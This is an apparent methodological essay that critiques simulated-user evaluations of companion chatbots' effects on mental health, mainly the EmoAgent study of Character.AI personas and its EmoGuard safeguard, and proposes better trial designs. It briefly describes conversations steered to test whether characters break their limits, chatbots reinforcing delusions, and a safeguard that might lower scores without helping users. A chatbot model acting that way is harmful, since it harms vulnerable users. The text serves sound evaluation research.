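Qiu and colleagues tested four characters on Character.AI, a platform where people chat with invented personalities. Each had more than five million recorded interactions. Possessive Demon is a human host under a demon's control, Joker treats life as a game, Sukuna is cruel and arrogant, and Alex Volkov is a domineering chief executive. Each character talked in two styles, Meow and Roar. Meow favours quick wit, while Roar adds more strategic reasoning.

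GPT-4o played the users. Each of three conditions (depression, delusion and psychosis) had three personas, and each persona had eight conversations with every character in each style. This makes 24 conversations for each combination of character, style and condition, or 576 in total, although an appendix gives the total as about 400. Each conversation lasted ten rounds and opened with a topic chosen to suit the persona's condition. The simulated users assessed themselves with the PHQ-9, the PDI or the PANSS before and after each conversation.

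The deterioration rate is the share of conversations after which the score was higher:

R = (1/N) Σ 1(S′ᵢ > Sᵢ)

Here Sᵢ is the score before conversation i, S′ᵢ is the score after it, and N is the number of conversations. The function 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The results, in percent, were:

| Condition and style | Possessive Demon | Joker | Sukuna | Alex Volkov | Average |
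|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, Meow | 29.2 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 34.4 |
| Depression, Roar | 20.8 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 100.0 | 44.8 |
| Delusion, Meow | 100.0 | 95.8 | 95.8 | 75.0 | 91.7 |
| Delusion, Roar | 95.8 | 100.0 | 91.7 | 91.7 | 94.8 |
| Psychosis, Meow | 33.3 | 58.3 | 58.3 | 41.7 | 47.9 |
| Psychosis, Roar | 29.2 | 25.0 | 58.3 | 45.8 | 39.6 |

The paper's headline figure, deterioration in more than 34.4% of simulations, is the lowest of the six averages. The average across all six is 58.9%.

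For depression, Qiu and colleagues also counted rises of at least 5 points, which clinical researchers treat as the smallest change that matters for an individual patient. In the Meow style, 8.3% of Possessive Demon's conversations and 4.2% of Sukuna's ended with such a rise, and none of Alex Volkov's did. In the Roar style, the rates were 4.2% for Possessive Demon, 8.3% for Sukuna and 29.2% for Alex Volkov. The paper gives no separate figure for Joker, but the other three characters account for all 10 of the rises this large in the 96 Roar conversations. Most rises were smaller, and 20 of the 43 in the Roar style were of one or two points.

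The differences between characters are the best evidence in the study. Depression scores rose after all 24 of Alex Volkov's Roar conversations but after only five of Possessive Demon's. Every character was tested with the same procedure, so an error that the procedure adds to all second scores can't explain this gap. Something in the conversations must have differed, which supports the claim that Alex Volkov is worse than Possessive Demon for these simulated users. But EmoAgent includes no neutral conversations, so it can't show how many of Possessive Demon's five rises would also have followed one.

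### Small rises and chance

The formula counts a rise of one point the same as a rise of ten, and it doesn't count improvement. If three scores change by +1, +1 and −8, the deterioration rate is 67%, even though the average score fell by two points. Qiu and colleagues group unchanged and improved scores together in their percentages, so a reader can't compare how many scores improved with how many worsened.

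People's scores also shift slightly when they answer the same questions twice. In *Development and Evaluation of HopeBot* (2025), 132 adults in the United Kingdom and China completed the PHQ-9 both on their own and with a chatbot that asked the questions aloud. The two totals agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.91, but only 45% of participants got the same total both times. If the remaining totals rose and fell equally often, about 27% of participants would count as having deteriorated from one version to the other.

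A worked example gives an idea of what chance could do in a simulation. Suppose that a conversation has no effect at all, and that each score varies at random around the same average with a standard deviation of 1.68 points. If the two scores are independent, their difference has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.68 = 2.38. Totals are whole numbers, so a rise of at least one point corresponds to a difference above 0.5 on a continuous scale, and a rise of at least five to a difference above 4.5. With a normal distribution,

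P(rise of 1 or more) = 1 − Φ(0.5 / 2.38) ≈ 0.42

P(rise of 5 or more) = 1 − Φ(4.5 / 2.38) ≈ 0.03

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. An evaluator would therefore report a deterioration rate of 42% for a chatbot that did nothing to anyone. That is close to EmoAgent's 34.4% and 44.8% for depression.

The 1.68 comes from Keough, whose models answered the PHQ-8 repeatedly at their default settings. EmoAgent set the temperature to 0 for its questionnaires, which usually makes repeated answers more alike, so the example isn't an estimate of EmoAgent's noise. It shows that a deterioration rate means little without the rate after a conversation that should have no effect. If chance produced rises of 5 points or more in only 3% of conversations, EmoAgent's seven such rises in 24 conversations would be extremely unlikely, assuming the conversations were independent.

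Temperature 0 doesn't remove the problem, because the second prompt also includes the chat. A model that always gives the same answer to the same text may give a different one when the text grows by ten rounds of conversation, whatever their content. Temperature 0 also creates a risk, because a persona probably gets the same first score before each of its eight conversations. If that score happens to be two points below what the model would typically answer for the persona, all eight conversations can look harmful.

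The result also depends heavily on which model plays the user. Qiu and colleagues repeated the depression test with Claude 3 Haiku in place of GPT-4o, and report average "scores" of 88.0 for Meow and 82.3 for Roar. These are almost certainly deterioration rates, because the PHQ-9 has a maximum of 27 and nearly all the individual figures, when read as percentages, are multiples of 1/24. The rates are about twice those for GPT-4o. Scores rose by at least 5 points after 21% to 54% of conversations, depending on the character and style, compared with 0% to 29% for GPT-4o.

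Qiu and colleagues interpret the second experiment as evidence that their findings are robust. The direction of the findings held, and in the Roar style, with both models, Alex Volkov ranked worst for large rises in score, followed by Sukuna and Possessive Demon. In the Meow style, the two models' rankings differed. Before any conversation, the two models had given 50 personas almost the same average PHQ-9 score, 17.0 and 17.1, so agreement on initial depression evidently doesn't imply agreement on how much a conversation changes the score.

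### What else differs between the two tests

The PHQ-9 covers the last two weeks, and ten rounds of chat take minutes. An unpleasant conversation doesn't change how many of the last 14 nights a person slept badly. Low spirits may affect how someone remembers those two weeks, so a small rise in score would be understandable. A rise of 5 points is harder to explain because it requires, for example, five symptoms to move from "several days" to "more than half the days" in one sitting.

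A simulated user has no past two weeks beyond what the text implies. Suppose the persona doesn't mention appetite, and in the sixth round the character says they have hardly eaten this month. Because of that remark, the model scores the appetite item higher, and the total rises. In the story, however, the character was already eating little before the chat began, so the score rose because they disclosed a symptom. A sympathetic chatbot that asks good questions might bring out more such symptoms than a rude one.

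A simulated user's score can change after a conversation because only the second test includes the chat history. EmoAgent builds its users with Patient-Ψ, which Sabour and colleagues class as a static method, meaning the character description stays the same throughout. Nearly all of the change in score must therefore come from the transcript. This supports the conclusion that the conversation changed the answers, but the chatbot's replies may not be the only cause, because the transcript also includes the user's own messages and the choice of topics.

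From the third round on, a separate program called the Dialog Manager checks whether the current topic is exhausted and, if so, gives the simulated user a new one. It does this partly to steer the conversation toward ethically sensitive areas and test whether the character can be pushed into breaking its limits. In one example, a user reports waking up more easily but still lacking motivation, and the Dialog Manager proposes talking about accepting depression as an illness. This is a reasonable way to look for bad replies, but a user led from one painful subject to the next may sound worse by the end no matter who they are talking to. The deterioration rate includes all of this decline as if the character had caused it.

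None of the noise considered so far can account for the results on delusion. If scores are equally likely to move up and down, no more than 50% should rise, and fewer if some stay the same. Rates of 91.7% and 94.8% require something that moves scores upward nearly every time. The characters may really have drawn the simulated users further into their delusions, as Qiu and colleagues suspect. The PDI's wording could contribute too, because it asks whether the respondent ever has a certain experience. Each odd belief that comes up in a chat can add a "yes", and a calming reply can't remove it, because the simulated user has still had the experience. Opening with a topic matched to the delusion makes such beliefs more likely to come up. A simulated user may also play along with a partner who speaks as a demon, and keep doing so when it fills in the questionnaire. The longer prompt could also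 change how the model answers.

A further experiment suggests that the procedure alone doesn't produce deterioration rates above 90%. Qiu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini play five characters, including two from the main test, Sukuna and Alex Volkov. For these two, the deterioration rates for delusion were between 50% and 67%, compared with 75% to 96% on Character.AI, so the chatbot seems to matter. But the researchers also raised the temperature to 1.2 in this experiment to get more varied conversations, which could explain some of the difference, and there was no neutral chat to compare even the lower rates with.

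To find out why scores rose, Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4o act as a psychologist and read the conversations that ended in deterioration. It most often attributed the deterioration to the characters encouraging isolation (about 28 times on average) and reinforcing negative beliefs (about 26 times). These causes are plausible, but Sukuna is presumably harsh in most conversations, including those after which the score stayed the same. Without the same counts for conversations without deterioration, we can't tell whether harshness was more common in the harmful ones.

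### Three personas and 24 conversations

Each rate in the table rests on 24 conversations but only three personas. If one persona is written so that almost any remark makes the character despair, its eight conversations will probably all end with a higher score. Statisticians estimate how many independent observations such data are worth with the formula

n = 24 / (1 + 7ρ)

where 7 is the number of other conversations the same persona had, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a persona. If ρ is 0.5, the 24 conversations are worth about five independent ones. For a deterioration rate of 33%, the margin of error then grows from about 19 percentage points to about 40.

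Qiu and colleagues don't break their results down by persona. For Alex Volkov in the Roar style, this hardly matters when counting any rise in score, since each of the three personas got worse in all eight of its conversations. It matters more for rises of at least 5 points, which occurred in seven conversations (29.2%), because a single persona could account for all seven.

The same mistake can have a large effect even in studies with far more data. Keough calculated that treating repeated answers to one prompt as independent would have made the standard errors four to seven times too small, so Keough compared averages over the repetitions.

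### EmoGuard and the risk of improving only the score

Qiu and colleagues also used the scores to develop a safeguard, EmoGuard. After every three turns, it reads the conversation and advises the character how to continue. One component looks for signs of distress in the user's messages, another looks for distorted thinking, and a third suggests where to take the conversation. A fourth combines their notes into brief advice that only the character sees.

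After a full set of conversations, the system can update EmoGuard's instructions using those in which the PHQ-9 score rose by at least three points. A language model searches these conversations for phrases or habits that may have caused the rise, and the system adds the model's findings to the instructions. The researchers allowed at most two such updates.

EmoGuard was tested on two characters, Alex Volkov in the Roar style and Possessive Demon in the Meow style. With both, no conversation using the safeguard ended with a score rise of 5 points or more. This was already true before EmoGuard's first update, so tuning on the scores can't be the reason. The first update reduced the share of Alex Volkov's conversations with a rise of more than 3 points from 8.3% to zero.

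How much of an improvement this was depends on which starting point one believes. The paper gives two different rates for each of three unguarded settings, all for rises of at least 5 points:

| Character and style | Main results | EmoGuard experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Volkov, Roar | 29.2% | 9.4% |
| Possessive Demon, Meow | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Sukuna, Meow | 4.2% | 33.3% |

The 29.2% for Alex Volkov is 7 of 24 conversations, which fits the total of 10 large rises in the Roar style. The 9.4% can't come from 24 conversations, because 2 of 24 is 8.3% and 3 of 24 is 12.5%. It could be 3 of 32 or 9 of 96. Qiu and colleagues don't explain the difference. They may have run a different number of new unguarded conversations, or one of the figures may be wrong.

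If the researchers did run new conversations, lower rates would be expected in the first two settings. They had chosen those settings because each had the highest rate reported for its style, and a rate that is high partly by luck tends to fall when measured again. An evaluator who compared the guarded conversations with the original 29.2% would credit EmoGuard with that fall as well. Selection can't explain the result for Sukuna, whose rate was eight times as high in the EmoGuard experiments. Unless that figure is a mistake too, unguarded rates can differ so much between experiments that each test of a safeguard needs a new comparison group.

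EmoGuard could also lower the PHQ-9 score without helping the user, by steering the character away from any talk of symptoms. The transcript would then contain fewer symptoms for the model to count on the second test, but a user who needed to talk about suicidal thoughts would have lost the chance. Even a guarded reply can fall short of good care. After EmoGuard's advice to sound calmer, Alex Volkov tells a user that everyone feels vulnerable, but that "only the weak let it control them". This is milder than the unguarded reply, which accuses the user of wasting his time, but few therapists would say it to a depressed patient.

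A lower threshold for tuning increases this risk. In the experiment with OpenAI's models, EmoGuard learned from every one-point rise, and deterioration rates fell by more than half. If many of those rises reflect chance or disclosure, EmoGuard is learning to avoid whatever the conversations happened to contain. Testing it with new personas, a different questionnaire and a different model as the simulated user would show whether the benefit extends beyond the scores used to tune it. Claude 3 Haiku would be an obvious choice for the simulated user because its scores rose much more often.

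### A design that could separate harm from the procedure

The most important addition is a neutral conversation. The same persona would talk for ten rounds, with the same opening topic and the same Dialog Manager, to a partner that listens and replies politely but gives no advice. The estimated effect of a character is then

(S′ − S) with the character − (S′ − S) with the neutral partner

Disclosure, steering and the longer prompt affect scores after conversations with both Alex Volkov and the neutral partner, so their effects largely cancel when the two are compared. If depression scores rose in 45% of conversations with Alex Volkov and 40% of those with the neutral partner, little of the increase could be attributed to Alex Volkov. If the neutral figure were 5%, the evidence for EmoAgent's conclusion would be much stronger.

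Sabour and colleagues have already written something close to such a partner. To compare ways of simulating therapy clients, they had every client talk for 15 turns to a therapist instructed not to teach techniques or push for a resolution. They didn't use this therapist to measure changes in mood. Haase and colleagues found that scores drifted up slightly after chats with a neutral listener. An evaluation that records every rise would have counted that drift as harm.

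A supportive conversation is also a useful comparison. Scores should fall after it, or at least rise less than after the neutral one. If supportive and cruel conversations both raise the score, the questionnaire is probably measuring how much the character has talked about symptoms.

Some studies vary the user instead. Weilnhammer and colleagues added psychologically healthy simulated users who wanted the same things from the chatbots as the vulnerable users did. The chatbots' replies to the healthy users were significantly less concerning. *Beyond Prompt* (2026), which simulates patients with cognitive impairment, also includes 100 transcripts from healthy controls, alongside 600 for each simulation method. In EmoAgent, a healthy persona could show whether Alex Volkov raises the score of anyone who talks to him, but it couldn't replace the neutral partner, because a healthy user has fewer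 symptoms to disclose. Steenstra and colleagues' self-help booklet is closer to a neutral partner, although it is itself a treatment and not a conversation.

Repeated baselines would show how much scores vary without a conversation. Repeating the same prompt at temperature 0 would reveal little, so the evaluator should use the default setting or vary the prompt, for example by adding an unrelated text as long as the chat. Qiu and colleagues gave the PHQ-9 three times to one randomly chosen persona, but they report only one set of item scores for each model, not the spread between attempts. In the audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues, ratings of the chatbot's behaviour had an intraclass correlation of 0.75 for a single run and 0.90 for the average of three, which suggests that even a few repetitions make ratings much more reliable. These figures can't be applied to the PHQ-9, which rates the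 simulated user.

Raters who don't know which partner the user had could check whether a higher score corresponds to anything in the text. Some partners, such as a demon, would be recognizable even with their names hidden, so raters could see only the user's first and last few messages, with references to the partner removed, and judge in which set the person seems worse. *Beyond Prompt* takes the smaller precaution of not letting its five human raters, who had also played therapists, rate conversations they had taken part in. The raters agreed well on how faithfully the simulated patients showed their impairments (0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), so careful human rating of such transcripts is feasible, at least for symptoms visible in the text.

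The questionnaire should cover the period in which a change could occur. After a ten-round chat, the questions should be about how the character feels at that moment, which the PANAS allows, although a language model's mood ratings also need checking. *PsychEval* (2026), a benchmark for counselling chatbots, uses the PANAS for immediate shifts in mood, and a 90-item symptom checklist and the Beck Depression Inventory for symptoms that should improve over several sessions. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared the social effects reported by human chatbot users and a control group on days 7, 14 and 21. An evaluator can't simply copy that schedule for simulated users, because the model has to invent what happens to them between sessions. The PHQ-9, which covers the previous two weeks, would then partly measure those invented events.

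The evaluator should average the score changes for each persona and count every persona once. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) applies the same principle to real users. Its roughly 187,000 conversations come from only 766 people, and where the analysis gives weight to each conversation, the standard errors account for similarity between conversations from the same person.

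With simulated users, the number of personas therefore matters far more than the number of chats. Suppose that the average change varies between personas with a standard deviation of 2 points. With three personas, the 95% margin of error for the overall change is about 5 points, as large as the change that matters clinically. With 30 personas, it is about 0.75 points. Giving each of 30 personas one conversation with a character and one with the neutral partner would take 60 conversations, 12 more than EmoAgent used to test how one character, in two styles, affected depression. Each persona's result would be noisier with only one conversation of each kind, but the results would come from 30 different personas.

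## What can be inferred about effects on real users

Suppose an evaluation includes a neutral partner, and PHQ-9 scores still rise more after conversations with Alex Volkov. The evaluator could conclude just that Alex Volkov writes harmful replies, or go as far as predicting that a third of depressed users would get worse. Each step toward the bolder conclusion needs a further assumption:

| Claim | Further assumption |
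|---|---|
| The chatbot wrote a harmful reply | The rater can recognise harm, and a real user might write such messages |
| Chatbot A does worse than chatbot B with the same simulated users | The users stay the same whichever chatbot they talk to |
| Real users would be affected in the same direction | People react to the chatbots as the simulated users do |
| They would be affected by the same amount | Scores move as far in people, over a comparable time |
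| The same proportion of them would get worse | Simulated users vary as much as real ones, in the right mix |

EmoAgent compares chatbots on the same simulated users. Its conclusion about vulnerable people requires at least assuming that these people would react in the same direction as the simulated users.

### Finding harmful replies before people do

The best argument for simulated users is that they can expose a chatbot's failures before a real person encounters them. Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that companies have tended to act only after someone came to harm, as when Character.AI added suicide prevention features after a lawsuit. The researchers collected 18 documented cases in which a chatbot contributed to addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis or suicide. They used GPT-5 to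 turn these into 2,160 scenarios with users of different ages, genders and incomes, and four language models replied to the users. GPT-5-mini judged that 37% of the replies it rated made further harm more likely.

One harmful reply is enough for this purpose, regardless of its effect on a user's score, as long as the message that prompted it is plausible and the rater recognises the harm. Neither condition is guaranteed. GPT-5-mini rated each reply without seeing the earlier conversation, and one of the models it rated was GPT-5, from the same developer. Belli and colleagues also say there is no clear standard for judging whether a message is realistic. Clinicians know how patients talk in therapy, but people are usually much more direct with chatbots.

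Every scenario derives from a case that ended badly, and the simulated users' messages follow clinical models of how a disorder progresses, so the user gets worse whatever the chatbot writes. The study therefore tests how chatbots respond to someone who is deteriorating. It can't show that they cause the deterioration, and the 37% is not an estimate of how often they harm people. *SimAI* (2026), which also uses simulated patients to elicit harmful replies, acknowledges that its safety findings depend on the simulator's validity.

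### Whether both chatbots meet the same user

Comparing two chatbots on the same personas may not be a controlled experiment, because a persona leaves much unsaid and the model playing it may fill the gaps differently with each chatbot. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, call this user drift. They give the example of a 30-year-old man who talks to two health coaches. The model may start to play him as a serious athlete with a coach who discusses exercise in technical terms, and as a less active man with a coach who speaks more generally.

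If x stands for the user's unstated traits and a for the chatbot, the average outcome Y in a trial with people is

Σ P(x) E[Y | a, x]

and in a simulation it is

Σ P(x | a) E[Y | a, x]

In the trial, random assignment gives each chatbot the same mix of people, P(x). In the simulation, the mix of simulated users can depend on the chatbot. Suppose a persona's description doesn't mention earlier episodes of depression, and that any conversation raises the PHQ-9 score by 4 points if the model simulates a user with a long history of depression and by 1 point if it simulates a user in a first episode. If the model simulates a long history in 70% of conversations with Alex Volkov and 30% of those with Possessive Demon, the average rises are 3.1 and 1.9 points. Alex Volkov looks worse, although the two characters have the same effect on any given user. A neutral partner does not solve this problem,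 because the model may simulate a different mix of users with that partner too.

Lin and colleagues tested for drift by asking simulated users about things the experiment could not have changed, such as their race or citizenship. They tested several models on opinion surveys and on conversations in which an assistant praised or criticised a book or film. The answers often differed between conditions. Adding details to the personas reduced the differences for many models, especially when the details concerned the subject of the experiment, but adding region, income, education and marital status sometimes made the differences larger.

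Evaluators could easily adapt the check to clinical questionnaires, which the study did not involve. After the chat, they could ask the simulated user how many episodes of depression it had before this year, or how old it was when the first one began. If the answers depend on which chatbot it talked to, evaluators should add those facts to the persona and repeat the test.

### The same chatbots with simulated and real users

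No published study appears to have run the same chatbot with simulated and real users and compared how their scores on a clinical questionnaire changed. The closest comparison, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), concerns preferences. In that study, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four chatbots about various topics, including their emotional wellbeing, and ranked the chatbots. GPT-4o then simulated each participant, based on the person's demographics and their own description of their values and preferences.

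Overall, the twins ranked the four chatbots in the same order as the people did, and the strength of their preferences was also similar (r = 0.98). This is encouraging for claims about which chatbot does better, but four chatbots can be ranked in only 24 ways, so a random ranking would match about 4% of the time. When GPT-4o ranked the chatbots by reading the people's own conversations, it swapped the top two.

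The twins predicted individual people's preferences poorly. A twin's favourite chatbot was also the person's favourite in 32.3% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own ratings and rankings identified the same favourite 68.8% of the time.

Simulated users also flattered or agreed with the chatbot more than people did, scoring 3.41 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 1.18 for people. When a person became more flattering, the chatbot tended to do the same in its next reply, but when a simulated user did, the chatbot became less flattering. If chatbots reinforce delusions through mutual agreement that builds up over many messages, a simulation could miss this effect. People's conversations varied more on emotional wellbeing than on any other topic, while the simulated conversations about it were much alike.

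Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared simulated and real customers of a shopping assistant that ran on GPT-4o. They chose 18 tasks, such as returning an order, at six levels of difficulty. At the hardest level, the assistant had failed in all five attempts with a simulated customer, and at the easiest it had succeeded in all five. People from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then tried four tasks each. The researchers measured the mismatch as

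E = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

where hᵢ and sᵢ are the success rates with people and with simulated customers at difficulty level i, and wᵢ is the share of people's attempts at that level.

For participants in the United States, the mismatch was 15.1 percentage points. The overall success rates were much closer, at 45.2% with people and 50% with simulated customers, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The assistant succeeded with 30.8% of people on the tasks it had always failed with simulated customers. It may have failed some of those tasks all five times by bad luck, which would explain part of the gap. Luck is less likely to explain the gap on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, where the assistant succeeded with only 39.0% of people.

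The mismatch was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The assistant's success rate on the full set of 115 tasks also varied with the simulator, from 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer to 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did.

Conversations with real and simulated customers also failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the customer alone for 62% of the failures with real customers and 40% of those with simulated ones. Real customers misunderstood things or followed only part of their instructions. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that simulated users rarely reproduce such friction. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), which compared 451 people with 31 simulators, describes the result as an "easy mode"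 for the system under test. Testing with simulated users can therefore miss failures that real users would cause.

These results bear only indirectly on mental health. A shopping assistant succeeds if it changes the right order and gives the customer the right information. A program can check both, and the customer's feelings don't count. The human customers were also following written instructions, so they too were playing a part. A depressed person has no such instructions, and success depends on whether that person changes. Seshadri and colleagues expect differences in personal style and culture to matter more in healthcare, but they didn't test this. Their study shows that simulated users can give misleading results even when success is easy to define, but it doesn't show how far off a deterioration rate might be.

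### Predicting the results of experiments

Social science offers some support for the assumption that people react in the same direction as simulated users. *Large language models can predict results social science experiments* covers 70 survey experiments with 119,330 Americans. GPT-4 simulated how participants would answer after reading each version of the material, and the researchers used those answers to calculate predicted effects. The predictions correlated strongly with the 469 actual effects and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. They also did well on studies that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, so GPT-4 could not have memorized those results. A working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, used slightly different data and reported a correlation of 0.85.

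*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models predicted the conclusions of field experiments, which take place in everyday settings, with an average accuracy of 78%. On 18% of the conclusions, however, accuracy was close to zero. Repeating the simulation would not reveal these errors, because the model would keep giving the same wrong answer.

Predictions are less reliable when an effect differs between groups, for example if a chatbot harms isolated people more than others. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) summarises replications in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects in published psychology experiments, but only 46% to 63% of the interactions, where an effect depends on another factor.

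In the same replications, language models often produced larger effects than people did, and sometimes produced significant effects where the original studies had found none, so simulated users may overstate the size of effects on real ones. A high correlation between simulated and human results does not rule this out, because tripling every predicted effect would leave the correlation unchanged.

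Some measures of accuracy give higher scores to exaggerated effects. In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 30 tests based on studies of people and scored their agreement with the human results from 0 to 100. The models averaged 50 to 64, and newer ones were not reliably better. On the tests of behaviour, the score depends on how much more common a behaviour is in one condition than in the other. A ratio of 1, meaning no effect, scores 50, and larger ratios in the right direction score more, even when they far exceed the human result. A score of 95 requires a ratio of about 63. The scores above 95 on some tests therefore suggest effects in the right direction, but probably much larger than those in people.

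None of these studies predicted changes in mood or loneliness, and there appears to be no published test of whether language models can. In a survey experiment, people read something and answer questions about it straight away, whereas how lonely someone feels after a month with a chatbot also depends on whom they met and what else happened. Simulated answers that look realistic at a single moment are also weak evidence that a model can predict such changes. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes this objection in its title.

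### What trials with people have found

Trials with people show how large the effects of chatbots tend to be. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voice versions, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. Participants used ChatGPT for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, about two and a half hours in total. The last column of the table shows how longer daily use was related to each outcome at the end of the study.

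| Outcome | Scale | Average at first measurement | Regression coefficient for daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | 2.22 | +0.03 |
| Socialising with people | 0 to 5 | 3.23 | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | 1 to 5 | 1.45 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use of the chatbot | 1 to 5 | 1.20 | +0.04 |

Heavier users did worse on all four outcomes. But participants decided how long to talk, so people whose lives were becoming lonelier may have talked more. On average, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly (−0.02 each), but every participant used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain those changes. Comparisons between the versions are firmer evidence because participants were randomly assigned to them. For the same amount of use, people given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than people who chose their own (0.03), but less dependent on the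 chatbot (−0.06).

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* randomly assigned 183 participants to talk to Replika, a companion chatbot, or, as a control, to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Talking to Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. But with about 90 people per group, a simple comparison of final scores would more likely than not miss a difference smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations. Repeated surveys make smaller differences somewhat easier to detect, but the trial still can't rule out small effects. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their social lives, on a measure that counted both helpful and harmful impacts.

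*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial that used some of the same kinds of questionnaire as evaluations with simulated users. The researchers assigned 2,028 British adults to chatbots that were more or less eager to form a relationship with them, and participants talked to the chatbots for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Right after a conversation, the relationship-seeking chatbots left people in a slightly better mood than the more distant ones did, by 2.5 percentage points, but this advantage shrank over the month. After four weeks, the difference on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and wellbeing was 0.00 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05.

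People who discussed emotional topics ended up slightly worse on that measure than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. If PHQ-9 totals had a standard deviation of 5 points, this would be a difference of 0.3 points after a month of conversations. EmoAgent recorded some rises of 5 points or more after ten rounds of chat. A further 1,506 people in the British study had only one conversation, and the type of chatbot and topic made no difference to their questionnaire scores a month later. EmoAgent gave its questionnaires immediately after the chat, so the two results don't contradict each other, but the British result makes it doubtful that a change in score after one session predicts a lasting change.

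Some effects of chatbots would not appear in a simulated conversation. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 625 ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for either one day or two weeks. The longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations and increased in-person contact, but did not significantly change participants' emotional state. Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and without it some asked friends or colleagues for help. An LLM judge reading their earlier chats might have found nothing wrong with any reply, because the chats would not show that participants were talking less with other people.

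Other products may have the opposite effect. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students given a wellbeing app became less lonely over a semester than a control group, though the difference was tiny (a standardised coefficient of −0.03). The app encourages users to connect with people in real life.

None of these trials focused on people with severe depression or psychosis, and a small average effect can hide serious harm to a few people. Still, the trials indicate that large effects on the average user are unlikely over a few weeks. Longer periods are harder to study. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, the platform EmoAgent tested, for about a year and links sustained companionship with lower wellbeing. However, only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey, and the study did not assign anyone to use or avoid the platform.

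### From an average effect to a proportion of users

Even if a simulation predicted the average effect correctly, it could be badly wrong about how many people get worse. Suppose a chatbot raises PHQ-9 scores by 0.5 points on average, in both simulated and real users, and the changes are normally distributed. If they have a standard deviation of 1 point, almost no one's score rises by 5 points or more. If the standard deviation is 3 points, about 9% of users have such a rise:

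1 − Φ((4.5 − 0.5) / 3) ≈ 0.09

A deterioration rate from a simulation can't serve as an estimate for real users until someone has compared it with the rate in real users. Simulated users tend to vary less than people, so a simulation could miss the users who react badly. It could also count too many, because exaggerated effects and chance variation between two runs both add to the number of large rises in questionnaire scores. The mix of simulated users would also have to match the mix of real users.

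### A study that could settle the question

Researchers would need to have people and their simulated counterparts talk to the same chatbots, then compare the changes in their scores. They should register the simulation's predictions before collecting any data from people after the conversations. Otherwise they could keep adjusting personas and prompts until the simulation matched the human results.

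Each participant would first complete the PHQ-9 and a mood questionnaire and describe their history and current life. The researchers would use these answers to build a persona for a simulated counterpart, including which symptoms the participant does and doesn't have. They would randomly assign each participant to one chatbot, while the counterpart could talk to every chatbot in the study. Participants and counterparts would answer the same questions, in the same format, at the same points. The researchers would also ask the counterparts about facts that can't change, to detect the drift that Lin and colleagues describe.

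The choice of chatbots involves a trade-off. With only three or four, a simulation could rank them correctly by luck, but small effects require large groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two chatbots, each needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²(1 − r²) / d²

participants, where r is the correlation between scores before and after. With d = 0.1, about the effect that Zhao and colleagues found for loneliness, and r = 0.7, this is 800 people per chatbot.

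One solution is to run two trials. The first would compare a dozen chatbots after a single session, using questions about current mood. Trials of this size are feasible. *A crowdsourced megastudy of 12 digital single-session interventions for depression* randomly assigned 7,505 American adults with elevated symptoms to one of 12 short interventions or a control condition. The second trial would follow users of three or four chatbots and a group without a chatbot for at least a month, using the PHQ-9 and a loneliness scale. To simulate these users, the researchers would have to decide in advance how to generate the events between sessions.

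The analysis could test the claims about real users separately. If the simulation identified which chatbots made people better or worse, it would support claims about direction. For the size of effects, the researchers could fit

real effect = a + b × simulated effect

across the chatbots. If a is near 0 and b is near 1, the amounts match, whereas b = 0.3 would mean that differences between chatbots are about a third as large in people as in the simulation. To test claims about proportions, they would compare the predicted and actual shares of people whose scores rose by at least 5 points, and the shares whose scores fell by as much.

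The simulation should also be tested against simpler ways of predicting people's outcomes, and it should do better than they do. One is to assume that no chatbot has any effect, which would have been nearly right for several of the trials above. Others are to use clinicians' forecasts or an LLM judge's ratings of the chatbots' replies. If the judge's ratings predicted outcomes as well as the simulated PHQ-9 scores did, evaluators could leave out the questionnaire.

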